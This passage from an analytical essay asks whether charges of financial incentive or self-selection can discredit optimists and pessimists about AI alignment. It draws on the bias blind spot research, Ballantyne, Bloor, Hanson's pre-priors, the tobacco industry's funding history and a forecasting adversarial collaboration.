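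Measuring the bias without this circularity would require comparing speakers' answers with the truth on questions that get settled. A contest between lab researchers and theorists to predict the results of the next safety tests would do this. If lab researchers consistently predicted too few failures and theorists too many, listeners could use the size of those errors in place of the invented 70%. But this would measure bias only about next year's models. A speaker's bias about superintelligence could easily be larger, because there are no results that could show she was wrong.

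## Do the charges apply equally to the people who make them?

Some critics say that researchers at AI companies are calm about alignment because they own shares in their employers, while others say that the leaders of the same companies sound alarmed for the same reason. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of the second accusation. The companies may talk about extinction to advertise their products, since a system capable of killing everyone should also be capable of helping a business. They may want to distract newspapers from the harm AI already does. Or they may want the government to restrict AI to a few large firms.

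Both accusations could be true, because people at the same company can have different interests. An evaluator's shares may lose value if she holds back a model, while her chief executive may gain from a law that holds back every company's models. But a critic who makes both accusations has to say beforehand which people the money will make calm and which it will make alarmed. If owning shares can explain any opinion, learning that someone owns them doesn't tell a listener which way to correct for their influence.

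### Hype and regulatory capture

The quarrel over motives intensified in October 2025, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark thinks that people who look closely at AI find a real creature, which they can't fully explain or predict. He said he was deeply afraid, but also optimistic about people's ability to align it.

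David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over its regulators. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of US airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

Clark's speech is a poor example of the strategy, because what he asked for would hardly keep a small company out of the market. He asked AI companies to listen to the public and to publish more data about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But he questioned his opponents' motives before Sacks questioned his. He told his audience that some people were spending tremendous amounts of money to persuade them that AI was only a tool.

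The accusation came back in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. Ough (2026) reported in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, wrote that someone had long been preparing the ground for this "psy op". Within days Musk had publicly backed Amodei. Sacks, who had left his post by then, said the companies wanted to form a cartel. He also said METR, which Amodei had suggested as an outside evaluator, was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

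Townhall's columnist made a more careful case, based on what Amodei had asked for. Amodei wanted third-party audits but said nothing about making companies liable for the harm their products do. A large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a start-up can't, whereas liability would cost Anthropic a good deal. In a second essay, published at the end of November, Amodei proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had just floated on the stock market at about $1.5 trillion, and predicted that the testers would come from organisations with ties to Anthropic and its investors.

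### Who pays for the warnings, and who pays for the backlash

Some critics tried to prove the charge by tracing money. Ough describes the work of Parker Thayer, a researcher who looked at the accounts that spread Coxon's resignation in its first few minutes and found that they belonged to people in the same funding networks as the AI companies. Much of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who have both invested in Anthropic. Townhall adds that Coxon had received a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, and that 76% of a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted him were foreign.

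The figure for foreign accounts means little unless we know how many such accounts usually repost popular messages in English. The funding may help explain how one man's resignation reached so many people so quickly, but not why he believed what he wrote. The scholarship may have introduced him to people who worry about AI, but that would support the charge of self-selection, not the charge of a plot to protect Anthropic. If Moskovitz and Tallinn wanted to protect their investments, they chose a risky way to do it. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the alarm by proposing to ban superintelligence, the technology Anthropic's investors hope the company will build.

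In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston studied the other side. He used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling people who worry about AI a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups close to the AI industry. Johnston concluded that the accusation applies equally to the accusers and their targets.

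He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, and he accepts that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings. He searched for attacks on AI safety, so he can show who made them but not which campaign was better organised. Comparing the two would require collecting all the posts about AI from the same fortnight and checking the funding of everyone who wrote them.

Even a complete record of who funds whom would mostly explain which opinions the public hears. A donor can pay a sincere person to speak more often without changing what she believes. If donors on both sides do this, the public hears from an unrepresentative selection of sincere people.

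### Alexander's three tests

Alexander thinks the stories about corporate plots are clearly false. He makes three claims in reply, which anyone can turn into tests of a charge about motives:

- Do people without the incentive believe the same thing?
- Did the accused believe it before they had the incentive?
- Would the alleged scheme pay?

As evidence that disinterested people agree, he cites the AI Impacts survey, in which about half of a mostly academic sample gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Both began campaigning about the danger in 2023, and Hinton put the chance of disaster between 10% and 50%.

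Alexander goes further and says that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. He can't know this, because nobody has put the same questions to comparable samples of both groups. His examples are also less independent than he suggests. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, just after saying that Hinton left Google to speak out. Others on his list, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, left AI companies because they were worried. They show that people can stay worried after giving up a financial stake, but since they left because of their worry, they don't show how worried outside experts are in general.

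The dates of their statements are better evidence. In October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to deal with the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped to get competing AI developers to cooperate on safety. Sam Altman's record is similar. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes a blog post from February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, in which he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

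Amodei held this opinion eight years before Anthropic existed, so the company's share price can't have caused it. The share price could still be one reason he holds the opinion now, or thinks his own company should be at the front. And the 2013 discussion that rules out the share price as the original cause also exposes him to the charge of self-selection, since it places him in Yudkowsky's circle of worried people from the start.

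It is harder to say whether the scheme would make money. A writer for the newsletter Big Technology argues that the warnings would be terrible marketing, because politicians responded to them with hearings and calls for pauses just when the companies needed to grow and sell shares. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* adds that AI companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, which would be odd if they thought such talk was good for business. The journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter found that, by late 2024, Musk was the only head of one of the largest technology companies to have said outright that AI might wipe out humanity. Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. If such warnings helped sell AI, we would expect more of these executives to make them.

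But these people sell different things. A law that burdens small developers might help Anthropic while hurting Meta, which gives some of its models away, or Nvidia, which wants as many customers as possible. So talking about extinction might still pay for Anthropic, even though the others show no interest in it. Anthropic also reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion despite its warnings. But Amodei says the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which must be expensive. Anyone can argue plausibly that the warnings raise profits or that they lower them, and people sometimes pursue schemes that were never going to work, so this is the weakest of the three tests.

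The tests are good evidence against the idea that AI companies invented the danger. They are weaker against the complaint in Townhall, which is about the remedy, because they only address whether people believe in the danger. Amodei may have been sincerely afraid since 2013 and still prefer, without noticing it, the kind of regulation that suits his company. To test that, someone could ask people who fear AI but have no connection with Anthropic whether they also prefer audits to liability. Even a hostile article, The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, grants that most of the people giving warnings are sincere, but objects that the corporate version of the warnings is commercially useful. Lawmakers should take that objection seriously when they choose between remedies, but it is not a reason to think that AI is safe.

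### The same tests on optimists and pessimists

Plenty of people without shares in AI companies are optimistic. Three-quarters of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of the worst outcomes below 25%, and in Field's survey academics were nearly as likely as people in industry to think that others overstate the risk. So optimism doesn't need a financial explanation any more than worry does. This is only rough evidence about lab researchers, since people can think extinction is unlikely without being confident in today's methods, and some academics hope for jobs or grants from AI companies. We also don't know how many lab researchers are optimists, because nobody has surveyed a representative sample of them.

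There is even less information about what lab researchers thought before they were hired. The nearest thing is the public record of a few chief executives. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Altman and Amodei both sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman said in 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay about how good the future could be. The incentive charge predicts this kind of change within a person. However, both men were calling for a slowdown in 2026, when they had far more money at stake. The companies' interests may have changed, from reassuring investors in 2024 to restraining competitors in 2026, but a critic who adjusts the motive every time the opinion changes isn't testing the charge. The two men may also have been responding to what AI was doing.

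Nobody accuses ordinary lab researchers of a scheme, so the question is whether they benefit from being optimistic. Ines does, because optimism like hers serves her financial interest as a shareholder and eases her conscience. The incentive charge is stronger here than the charge that companies profit from alarm, because the benefit is direct and doesn't depend on how Congress reacts, but it establishes only that she has a motive.

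The tests need adjusting to fit the self-selection charge. If pessimism came only from belonging to a worried community, outsiders shouldn't share it. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed after long careers in mainstream AI research, which suggests that people can become seriously worried in other ways. Kokotajlo is more confident in his pessimism, putting the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, far above the top of Hinton's range. Such estimates are rare outside the community, which could be the result of selection or of good arguments.

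Evidence that someone held a view early weakens the charge that money caused it but supports the charge of self-selection. When Amodei was worried before he had a company, that rules out money as the original cause. When a theorist was worried before he joined the community, that is what his critics claimed. A theorist who became worried only after joining escapes the self-selection charge, but critics can then say that his new friends persuaded him. To clear himself, he needs to show what changed his mind and that it was a good reason. Nobody has tracked a large group of people as they entered the field to see when their estimates changed.

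Pessimistic theorists usually earn less than they could at an AI company, but pessimism can bring other rewards. The writer for Big Technology mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups for people who denounce their former employers, but thinks this doesn't invalidate what they say. Social pressure may matter more to people who stay in AI safety. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* tells of a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he said so, people asked whether he was more than 99% certain and urged him to keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. Their argument is reasonable if the stakes are high enough, but it also lets a community carry on unchanged when a member concludes that its main problem will probably be solved. This is a single anecdote, and no survey has measured how common such conversations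 are.

### The bias blind spot

People on both sides see these influences much more easily in their opponents than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) set out to measure how strongly different people show it and what it predicts.

Participants read short, neutral descriptions of 14 common biases, such as doing or believing something because many other people do. They rated how far they showed each bias themselves and how far the average American did, on a scale from 1 to 7. A person's score was the average gap between the two ratings. In the first study, 172 people took part online. On average, they gave the average American 5.73 for following the crowd and themselves 3.60. For judging political candidates by one's own interests, they gave the average American 5.75 and themselves 4.75. They rated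 the average American as more biased than themselves on all 14 biases, and when 83 of them repeated the test eight days later, their scores had changed little.

A second study, of 661 people, found an average gap of 1.48 points. About 85% of participants rated themselves as clearly less biased than a typical person, and only one gave a clearly more biased self-rating. The 85% can't all be right, but some of them might be. To find out, Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 of the participants a long decision-making test that checked, for instance, whether they threw good money after bad. People who thought themselves unusually unbiased did no better or worse than anyone else.

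The third study tested whether this is simply vanity. People with high scores were more likely than others to think themselves above average at easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, but also more likely to think themselves below average at hard ones, such as juggling. A vain person would claim to be above average at both. Scopelliti and colleagues think that high scorers focus on their own case without considering how others do. People look for bias in themselves by searching their own thoughts, where biases leave no trace, but have to look for it in other people's behaviour.

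People with higher scores also gave less weight to advice. In the fourth study, 178 participants guessed the weights of 30 household objects, saw what they believed was another participant's guess, and could then revise their own. On average, people with fairly low scores moved only 22% of the way towards the other guess, and people with fairly high scores moved 16%.

In the fifth study, 297 people read either an unrelated article or a short lesson about the error of attributing someone's behaviour to character when the situation explains it. The lesson clearly reduced errors only among people whose blind-spot scores were below 2.55, and Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that thinking yourself unbiased can stop you from improving. But high scorers may have gained less because they had fewer errors to correct. In the study's estimates, people with higher scores made fewer errors among those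 who read the unrelated article, while the score made almost no difference among those who read the lesson.

The participants were paid volunteers on a website, comparing themselves with an average American. Nobody has asked lab researchers and theorists to take the test and rate each other, but their disputes contain the same mistake about evidence. The Anthropic employee who defended holding equity said they had never noticed the share price affecting their arguments, but introspection was unlikely to reveal such an effect. A theorist who tries to remember adopting a belief to please his friends will probably not recall doing so either.

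### What it takes to dismiss an opponent

The blind spot is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a disputed belief by calling the other side biased. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), examines four ways of doing this.

You could dismiss anyone who disagreed with you by reasoning that you are right, that your opponent is as clever and well informed as you are, and that only bias can explain her mistake. A charge of bias is justified when the evidence is so strong that any fair-minded person would accept it. We have such evidence against people who think the Earth is flat, but neither side has it about superintelligence.

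A better method is to point to a specific influence. Ballantyne borrows an example from David Christensen, in which you are at a school music contest and are sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man beside you disagrees, and you then learn he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion, because fathers are poor judges of their own children. But suppose he is also a professional judge, trained to avoid favouritism. Then being Aksel's father isn't enough reason to discount his opinion, and you also need to know whether the training worked.

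To discount Ines's optimism in this way, Martin needs reason to think that shares distort judgements about alignment, that Ines has shares, and that nothing in her situation corrects the distortion. He must also have looked for something that does. Her daily work with the models might correct it, as the judge's training might correct the judge's bias. Ballantyne warns that people seldom look, because when someone disagrees with them they look for bias and stop once they find it. He cites an experiment in which students who opposed the American invasion of Iraq saw more self-interest in the president's decision than students who supported it.

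Martin's argument also debunks his own view if he is subject to a similar influence. If he says that Ines's colleagues have shaped her views, she can ask whether his reading group has shaped his. In the final method, Martin makes this comparison explicit by arguing that one of them must be biased and he isn't, so Ines must be. This depends entirely on how well he can judge his own bias, which people do badly.

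Ballantyne compares judging your own bias to flying a small aircraft at high altitude. Lack of oxygen ruins a pilot's reasoning while leaving her convinced that it is fine. If she knows she may be affected, going over her fuel calculations again won't help, and she needs an instrument that measures oxygen. Similarly, someone who may be biased needs a check that doesn't rely on how unbiased he feels. Ballantyne thinks such checks are rare. Even deliberately arguing against your own view can leave you surer of it. He concludes that we can dismiss opponents less often than we would like, and should therefore be less confident about controversial questions.

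This applies to people who have a view to protect. Someone with no opinion about alignment can discount both Ines and Martin without claiming to be less biased than either, though she may still overestimate how biased they are. Ballantyne also allows that there are easy cases, such as climate scientists paid by the oil industry. He thinks we can reasonably discount them because we have good independent evidence about the effects of such payments.

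He also mentions a way to discount agreement without making any claim about anyone's psychology. A juror knows that a lawyer will call only experts who support her case, so the juror can give their agreement less weight even if each expert is perfectly fair. The self-selection charge can work the same way. A critic doesn't have to show that any theorist thinks badly, only that the group consists mostly of people who were going to agree anyway. This makes the charge easier to make honestly, provided the critic also asks how his own group formed.

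### Same kind of explanation, different origins

The sociologist David Bloor turned a similar demand into a rule for research. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), he objected to the habit of explaining false beliefs by ambition, politics or social pressure, and true ones by saying that people had followed the evidence. His symmetry principle requires sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. He added that the rule must also apply to sociologists' own beliefs.

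An optimist breaks this rule if she says that theorists are gloomy because of their friends but lab researchers are hopeful because they have seen the results. So does a pessimist who attributes optimism to money and pessimism to clear thinking. Each should ask how friends, money and evidence influenced both sides. This is especially sensible when nobody yet knows which belief is true, because an investigator who explains true and false beliefs differently has to assume from the start which is which.

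Bloor's principle doesn't imply that all beliefs are equally well founded. Imagine two thermometers that both read 20 degrees. The same physics of glass and mercury explains both readings, but one thermometer would have shown a different number if the room had been colder, and the other is stuck at 20. Knowing that the same kind of explanation covers both isn't enough to tell which one responds to temperature. Money and friendship can likewise affect the beliefs of two people, only one of whom would have changed her mind if the facts had been different.

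In *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) works out what people commit themselves to when they think their own priors, the beliefs they start from, are better than other people's. He points out that standard models of belief treat everyone's priors as common knowledge, and so can't represent what people think about where their priors came from. Hanson gives each person a "pre-prior", a further set of beliefs about how people came to have their priors. He requires your prior to match what you would believe if you started from your pre-prior and then learned which prior you had.

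Suppose that Ines and Martin have the same evidence and differ only in temperament. Ines, who is hopeful, starts with a probability of 0.8 that today's methods will suffice for alignment, and Martin, who is gloomy, starts with 0.2. Suppose also that Ines would have said 0.5 if she had set aside her temperament. If she was equally likely to become hopeful whether or not the methods will suffice, her hopefulness is no evidence about them, and she should go back to 0.5. To keep 0.8, she must think she was four times as likely to become hopeful if the methods will suffice as if they won't. She must also think that Martin's gloominess has no such connection with the facts. To keep 0.2, Martin must think that his gloominess has such a connection and her hopefulness doesn't. If they agreed about where both temperaments came from, they would have to adopt the same prior.

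It is hard to imagine how a person's inborn temperament could be connected to the difficulty of aligning a machine. Hanson says you have no basis for thinking your prior is more accurate than other people's unless you have some basis for thinking it came from a process that tracks the truth better. Ines can still think her prior is more accurate, but only if she also thinks it came from a better process, and she should be able to give a reason for thinking so.

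The result covers only part of the dispute. Ines and Martin probably disagree mostly because they have read and seen different things, rather than because of temperament, and they can address that by exchanging evidence. Philosophers can also reject Hanson's requirement. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes Hanson's paper as unusually interesting but "not clearly right". One difficulty is that the pre-prior must have come from somewhere too. If Ines has to justify the origin of every starting point, she will never finish. White had the same worry about demanding independent support for all our reasoning.

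### Why one charge can be stronger than another

When someone answers a charge of bias with the same charge, the two don't necessarily cancel out, though onlookers often decide that they do. If two drivers collide and each accuses the other of having been drunk, a breath test may show that only one of them was.

The charges about AI also have unequal support, even when they blame the same company shares. Dated records contradict the claim that Amodei made up his fear of AI to help sell Anthropic's products. The claim that owning shares makes lab researchers more optimistic is stronger. No such records contradict it, the motive is plain, and evidence from medicine and toxicology gives it some support, though nobody has measured the effect at an AI company and many people who work at these companies are frightened of AI.

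The self-selection charge is clearly right that worried people join and stay in the worried community, and surveys of those who attend its talks or work in it support this. Critics have much less evidence that something other than good reasons worried these people. For the incentive charge, by contrast, critics have yet to show that money produced a researcher's optimism. If it did, it would be easy to see why that should count against her belief.

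## Can the origins of the two views ever settle how hard alignment is?

Suppose the critics on both sides proved that Ines is optimistic only because of her shares and Martin is pessimistic only because of his friends. A listener who had been relying on them would have to return to the view she held before hearing them. She would have learned nothing about how hard alignment is, because that depends on how AI systems respond to training.

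Going back to the prior would at least produce agreement if everyone had the same one, but optimists and pessimists don't.

### Two starting points

An optimist's prior usually comes from the history of technology, where people have generally made new machines safe by trial and error. A pessimist is more likely to start from the observation that nobody has ever controlled something more capable than themselves. If the optimist's starting point leads them to give today's methods a 90% chance of being enough for alignment, and the pessimist's leads them to give 10%, they will still be 80 points apart after both give all testimony no weight.

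A listener who doesn't know which comparison to trust could weight the two equally and arrive at 50%. If she gave the history of technology 80% of the weight, she would arrive at 74%. What she has learned about Ines's shares doesn't help her choose between those weights.

Both comparisons are imperfect. Aeroplanes crashed one at a time and left wreckage for engineers to study. Even when people can study the damage, they can be slow to act on it. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. The pessimist can point out that many species of large mammal died out after humans arrived, but those animals didn't build humans or decide what to reward them for. People also control others who know far more than they do, as when a board dismisses a chief executive, but no chief executive is so capable that she could ignore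 the board, the courts and the police.

The better comparison for AI depends on whether failures will come gradually and whether people can recover from them. Koçak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared Yann LeCun's reasoning with Roman Yampolskiy's. LeCun draws an analogy to jet engines, which designers refined over decades without a general theory of safety. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug.

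The language models that did the comparison found seven differences between the two men and judged whether each would disappear if the men settled an earlier one. Four of the seven depended on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two independent disagreements were about whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the usual history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. So people who try to defend their priors soon end up arguing about AI again, and they can't learn how gradually it will improve from either man's biography.

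### When you can check the argument

A listener who can follow an expert's reasoning has even less use for the expert's biography. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains why. One fact screens off another when learning the first makes the second irrelevant. In his example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time when it is running. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you can see the sprinkler running, the chance is 90%, whether or not it is night.

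Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion has the same structure:

truth → quality of the arguments → what experts believe

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments tend to believe it. When you know only what an expert believes, you can infer that she has probably seen a good argument, and from that you can infer that the claim is probably true. But once you have the argument itself, her belief has nothing to add:

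P(true | argument and expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

An expert's motives affect only the last step, from the arguments to what she believes. Another of Yudkowsky's examples, a roll of two dice, helps show what follows. The two numbers are independent, but if you know that they add up to seven and that one is a six, the other must be a one. Similarly, Ines's job has no bearing on whether there is a good argument for today's methods. But if you know that she says "safe", her job and a good argument become rival explanations of why she says it. Evidence for one then makes the other less likely, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

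The numbers in this example are invented. Your prior probability that today's methods will suffice is 50%. If they will, there is an 80% chance that a strong argument for them exists, and if they won't, the chance is 20%. Ines says "safe" whenever she has a strong argument, and there is a 70% chance that her job would make her say it whether or not she has one.

| What you know | Probability that today's methods will suffice |
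|---|---|
| Ines says "safe" | 0.55 |
| Ines says "safe", and her job had no influence | 0.80 |
| Ines says "safe", and her job would have made her say it anyway | 0.50 |
| You have read her argument, and it is strong | 0.80 |
| You have read her argument, and it is weak | 0.20 |

Learning about her job can put your estimate anywhere between 0.50 and 0.80 before you read the argument, but it makes no difference once you have read it. Someone who has worked through the audits that Jan Leike cites, and knows how Anthropic chose them, has no further reason to consider who employs him. Likewise, a reader who has understood Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that engineers will get only one try has no further reason to consider how they came to believe it.

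Yudkowsky still gives authority some weight. An experienced expert is more likely to know about counterevidence, and you can't tell from a less experienced person's argument what they have missed. He would trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than himself if both made the same statement about probability, because Jaynes had fifty more years of experience. But he also found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and experience is no reason to accept a result that the algebra shows is wrong.

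### How motives become relevant again

Using the table requires being able to tell a strong argument from a weak one. Many people can't, and some know it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander says he has never heard a coherent reply to the argument that we live in a computer simulation, and has never met anyone who fully accepts it either. He finds this reluctance commendable. If bad arguments persuade you as often as good ones do, being persuaded by an argument is no evidence for its conclusion. You then have to go by who is speaking, so their motives are relevant again.

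Most people who hear about alignment are partly in this position. They can understand the claim that engineers will get only one try, and can notice when a reply doesn't address it. But they can't judge whether honesty trained into a weak model would survive in a much stronger one, because that takes technical knowledge, and the people who have it disagree.

Experts may also have reasons they can't put into words. After years of work, Ines may sense when a model is bluffing, and Martin may feel that a new safety proposal has the same flaw as a dozen earlier ones without being able to say what the flaw is. Their beliefs can therefore still be evidence to someone who has read all their arguments, because those beliefs also reflect experience that the arguments leave out. To know how much an intuition is worth, a listener has to know how the person acquired it. A doctor who sees within days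 whether her patients recover can develop very good instincts. Ines gets that kind of feedback about her current models, so her hunches about next month's model deserve some respect. Nobody has had any feedback about superintelligence, which is a reason to distrust intuitions about it, even from people with no motive to prefer one view.

Motives also matter when they determine which arguments you get to see. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this with a game show in which money is hidden in one of three rooms. You choose room 1, and the host opens room 2, which is empty. If he always opens an empty room that you didn't choose, the chance that the money is in room 3 is two in three. If he always opens room 2 whatever is in it, the chance is one in two. If he opens a room only when you have chosen the room with the money, the chance is zero. You see the same empty room in all three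 cases, but what you should infer depends on the rule he follows.

The same goes for an AI company's audits. The company decides which results to publish, so its motives are relevant even to a reader who has checked every step. Those motives would matter much less if auditors announced their tests in advance and published all the results. Otherwise, readers have to guess what rule the company used to select results, and Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that having to guess such a rule also causes mathematical trouble for the standard Bayesian approach.

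Arguments can be missing even when nobody has hidden them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives the example of "fast take-off", the idea that AI could become vastly more capable than people within a very short time. In the early 2000s the arguments for this idea had significant gaps, and people who favoured it hadn't yet dealt with many possible objections. When others later published arguments for a slower take-off, a number of people became much more sympathetic to the slower view. The self-selection charge suggests which side's arguments are more likely to be missing, but it can't show what those arguments are or whether they are any good.

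### When debunking can decide what an outsider should believe

The argument that origins can settle something is strongest for people who have only testimony to go on. Suppose a legislator has an hour to spend on AI before she votes, and she thinks today's methods will be enough only because the people who build AI seem to think so. If she learns that their pay would have led them to think so whether or not it was true, she should stop believing it. She also meets Vavova's requirement of independent evidence, because what she has learned about pay doesn't depend on any opinion about alignment.

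Successfully debunking only one side, whichever it is, can shift the legislator's estimate enough to change her vote. If she starts with a 0.50 probability of "safe", and one of the earlier unbiased experts says "safe" and the other says "unsafe", she will be at 0.30. If she then learns that the reassuring expert's opinion is uninformative, she should drop to 0.125. If she learns instead that the worried expert's opinion is uninformative, she should rise to 0.75.

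In that sense debunking can determine what an outsider should believe, but not how hard alignment is. Two legislators who happened to learn about different people's motives could reasonably end up at 0.125 and 0.75, even though the difficulty of alignment is the same for both. Each should also abandon her conclusion as soon as someone gives her a good argument she can follow. The example also assumes that somebody has proved an expert's word worthless, which nobody has done for lab researchers or theorists as a group.

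### What following the money did for tobacco

People who think motives settle scientific disputes often mention the tobacco industry, which paid for research and publicity that cast doubt on the harm its products did. The case is a good test of this view because we now know who was right.

In 1950 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients with other illnesses. Only two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. Doll and Hill then asked British doctors about their smoking habits and tracked the causes of death among about 40,000 of them. Smokers were far more likely to die of lung cancer, and the risk rose with the amount they smoked.

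The most able critic of this work was Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics. He suggested that certain genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer, in which case quitting would not lower their risk. Fisher was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers and enjoyed smoking a pipe. These are good reasons to be wary of him, but they don't show that no such genes exist. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues addressed the suggestion itself. If smokers are nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, and a gene explains the whole difference, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a gene.

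The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Most of the tobacco industry's internal documents became public only in the 1990s, about thirty years after epidemiologists had answered the scientific question.

Exposing the industry's funding did help show how divided scientists really were. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of secondhand smoke. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it wasn't harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. A reader who counted every review would have found 39 concluding that it was harmless and 67 that disagreed, and might have thought the question was still open. If she left out those with industry links, she would have found 10 against 65. This is the sort of help our legislator needs, and companies that want to delay regulation have good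 reason to fear it. But those 65 reviews were worth trusting because researchers had studied people who lived with smokers and found them more likely to fall ill.

Research with suspicious funding can also reach a true conclusion. In 1943 Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger reported a link between smoking and lung cancer. They worked at an institute in Jena that studied the dangers of tobacco. Hitler's chancellery had helped to fund it, and the Nazi leadership opposed smoking for ideological reasons. Their conclusion was correct despite the regime's funding and ideology.

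In 1954, someone who knew only about the funding could have dismissed the tobacco industry's reassurances, but they would have needed Doll and Hill's data on patients to have a reason to think cigarettes cause cancer. We have no equivalent data for AI, because nobody has built a superintelligent system and recorded what happened. Studying people's motives can't replace that evidence for AI any more than it could for tobacco.

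### The adversarial collaboration

If motives can't settle the question, it makes sense to ask the two sides what would. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, tried this in April and May 2023. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, published in 2024, describes an adversarial collaboration (a joint study by people who disagree) with 22 participants, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were all subject experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts.

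Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those that should have an answer by 2030. For each crux, they estimated the risk for a yes answer and for a no answer. The institute could then calculate how much the answer should be expected to change each person's estimate and how much closer it should bring the two groups.

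| Median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

Most of the gap remained, and many of those who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that disagreement about AI risk doesn't come from a lack of information or of exposure to the other side's views. This seems right for these 22 people, but it doesn't rule out bias. People may keep their views after eight weeks of argument because they have different priors or because they are protecting beliefs that suit them.

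The groups disagreed about four main things: how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger. Only the second is directly about alignment. A sceptic could think alignment is extremely hard and still give a very low estimate because he doesn't expect such powerful AI this century. So we can't infer directly from the estimates in the table how hard either group thought alignment would be.

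The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a major fall in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The median sceptic gave AI a 30% chance of causing one of these outcomes, and the median concerned participant gave it 40%. So a good part of the original gap was about how soon things might go wrong and whether they would go as far as extinction.

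The Forecasting Research Institute also traced the disagreement to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants tended to start from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future. If an optimist and a pessimist each went back to their priors, they would probably still have the same disagreement.

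### Does accuracy show whom to trust?

The institute's 2022 tournament has not yet shown which group predicts better, so it does not offer a way around the argument about priors. In September 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. It also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these short-range questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

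The superforecasters and the experts had both badly underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve, and the experts 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of that happening so soon at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

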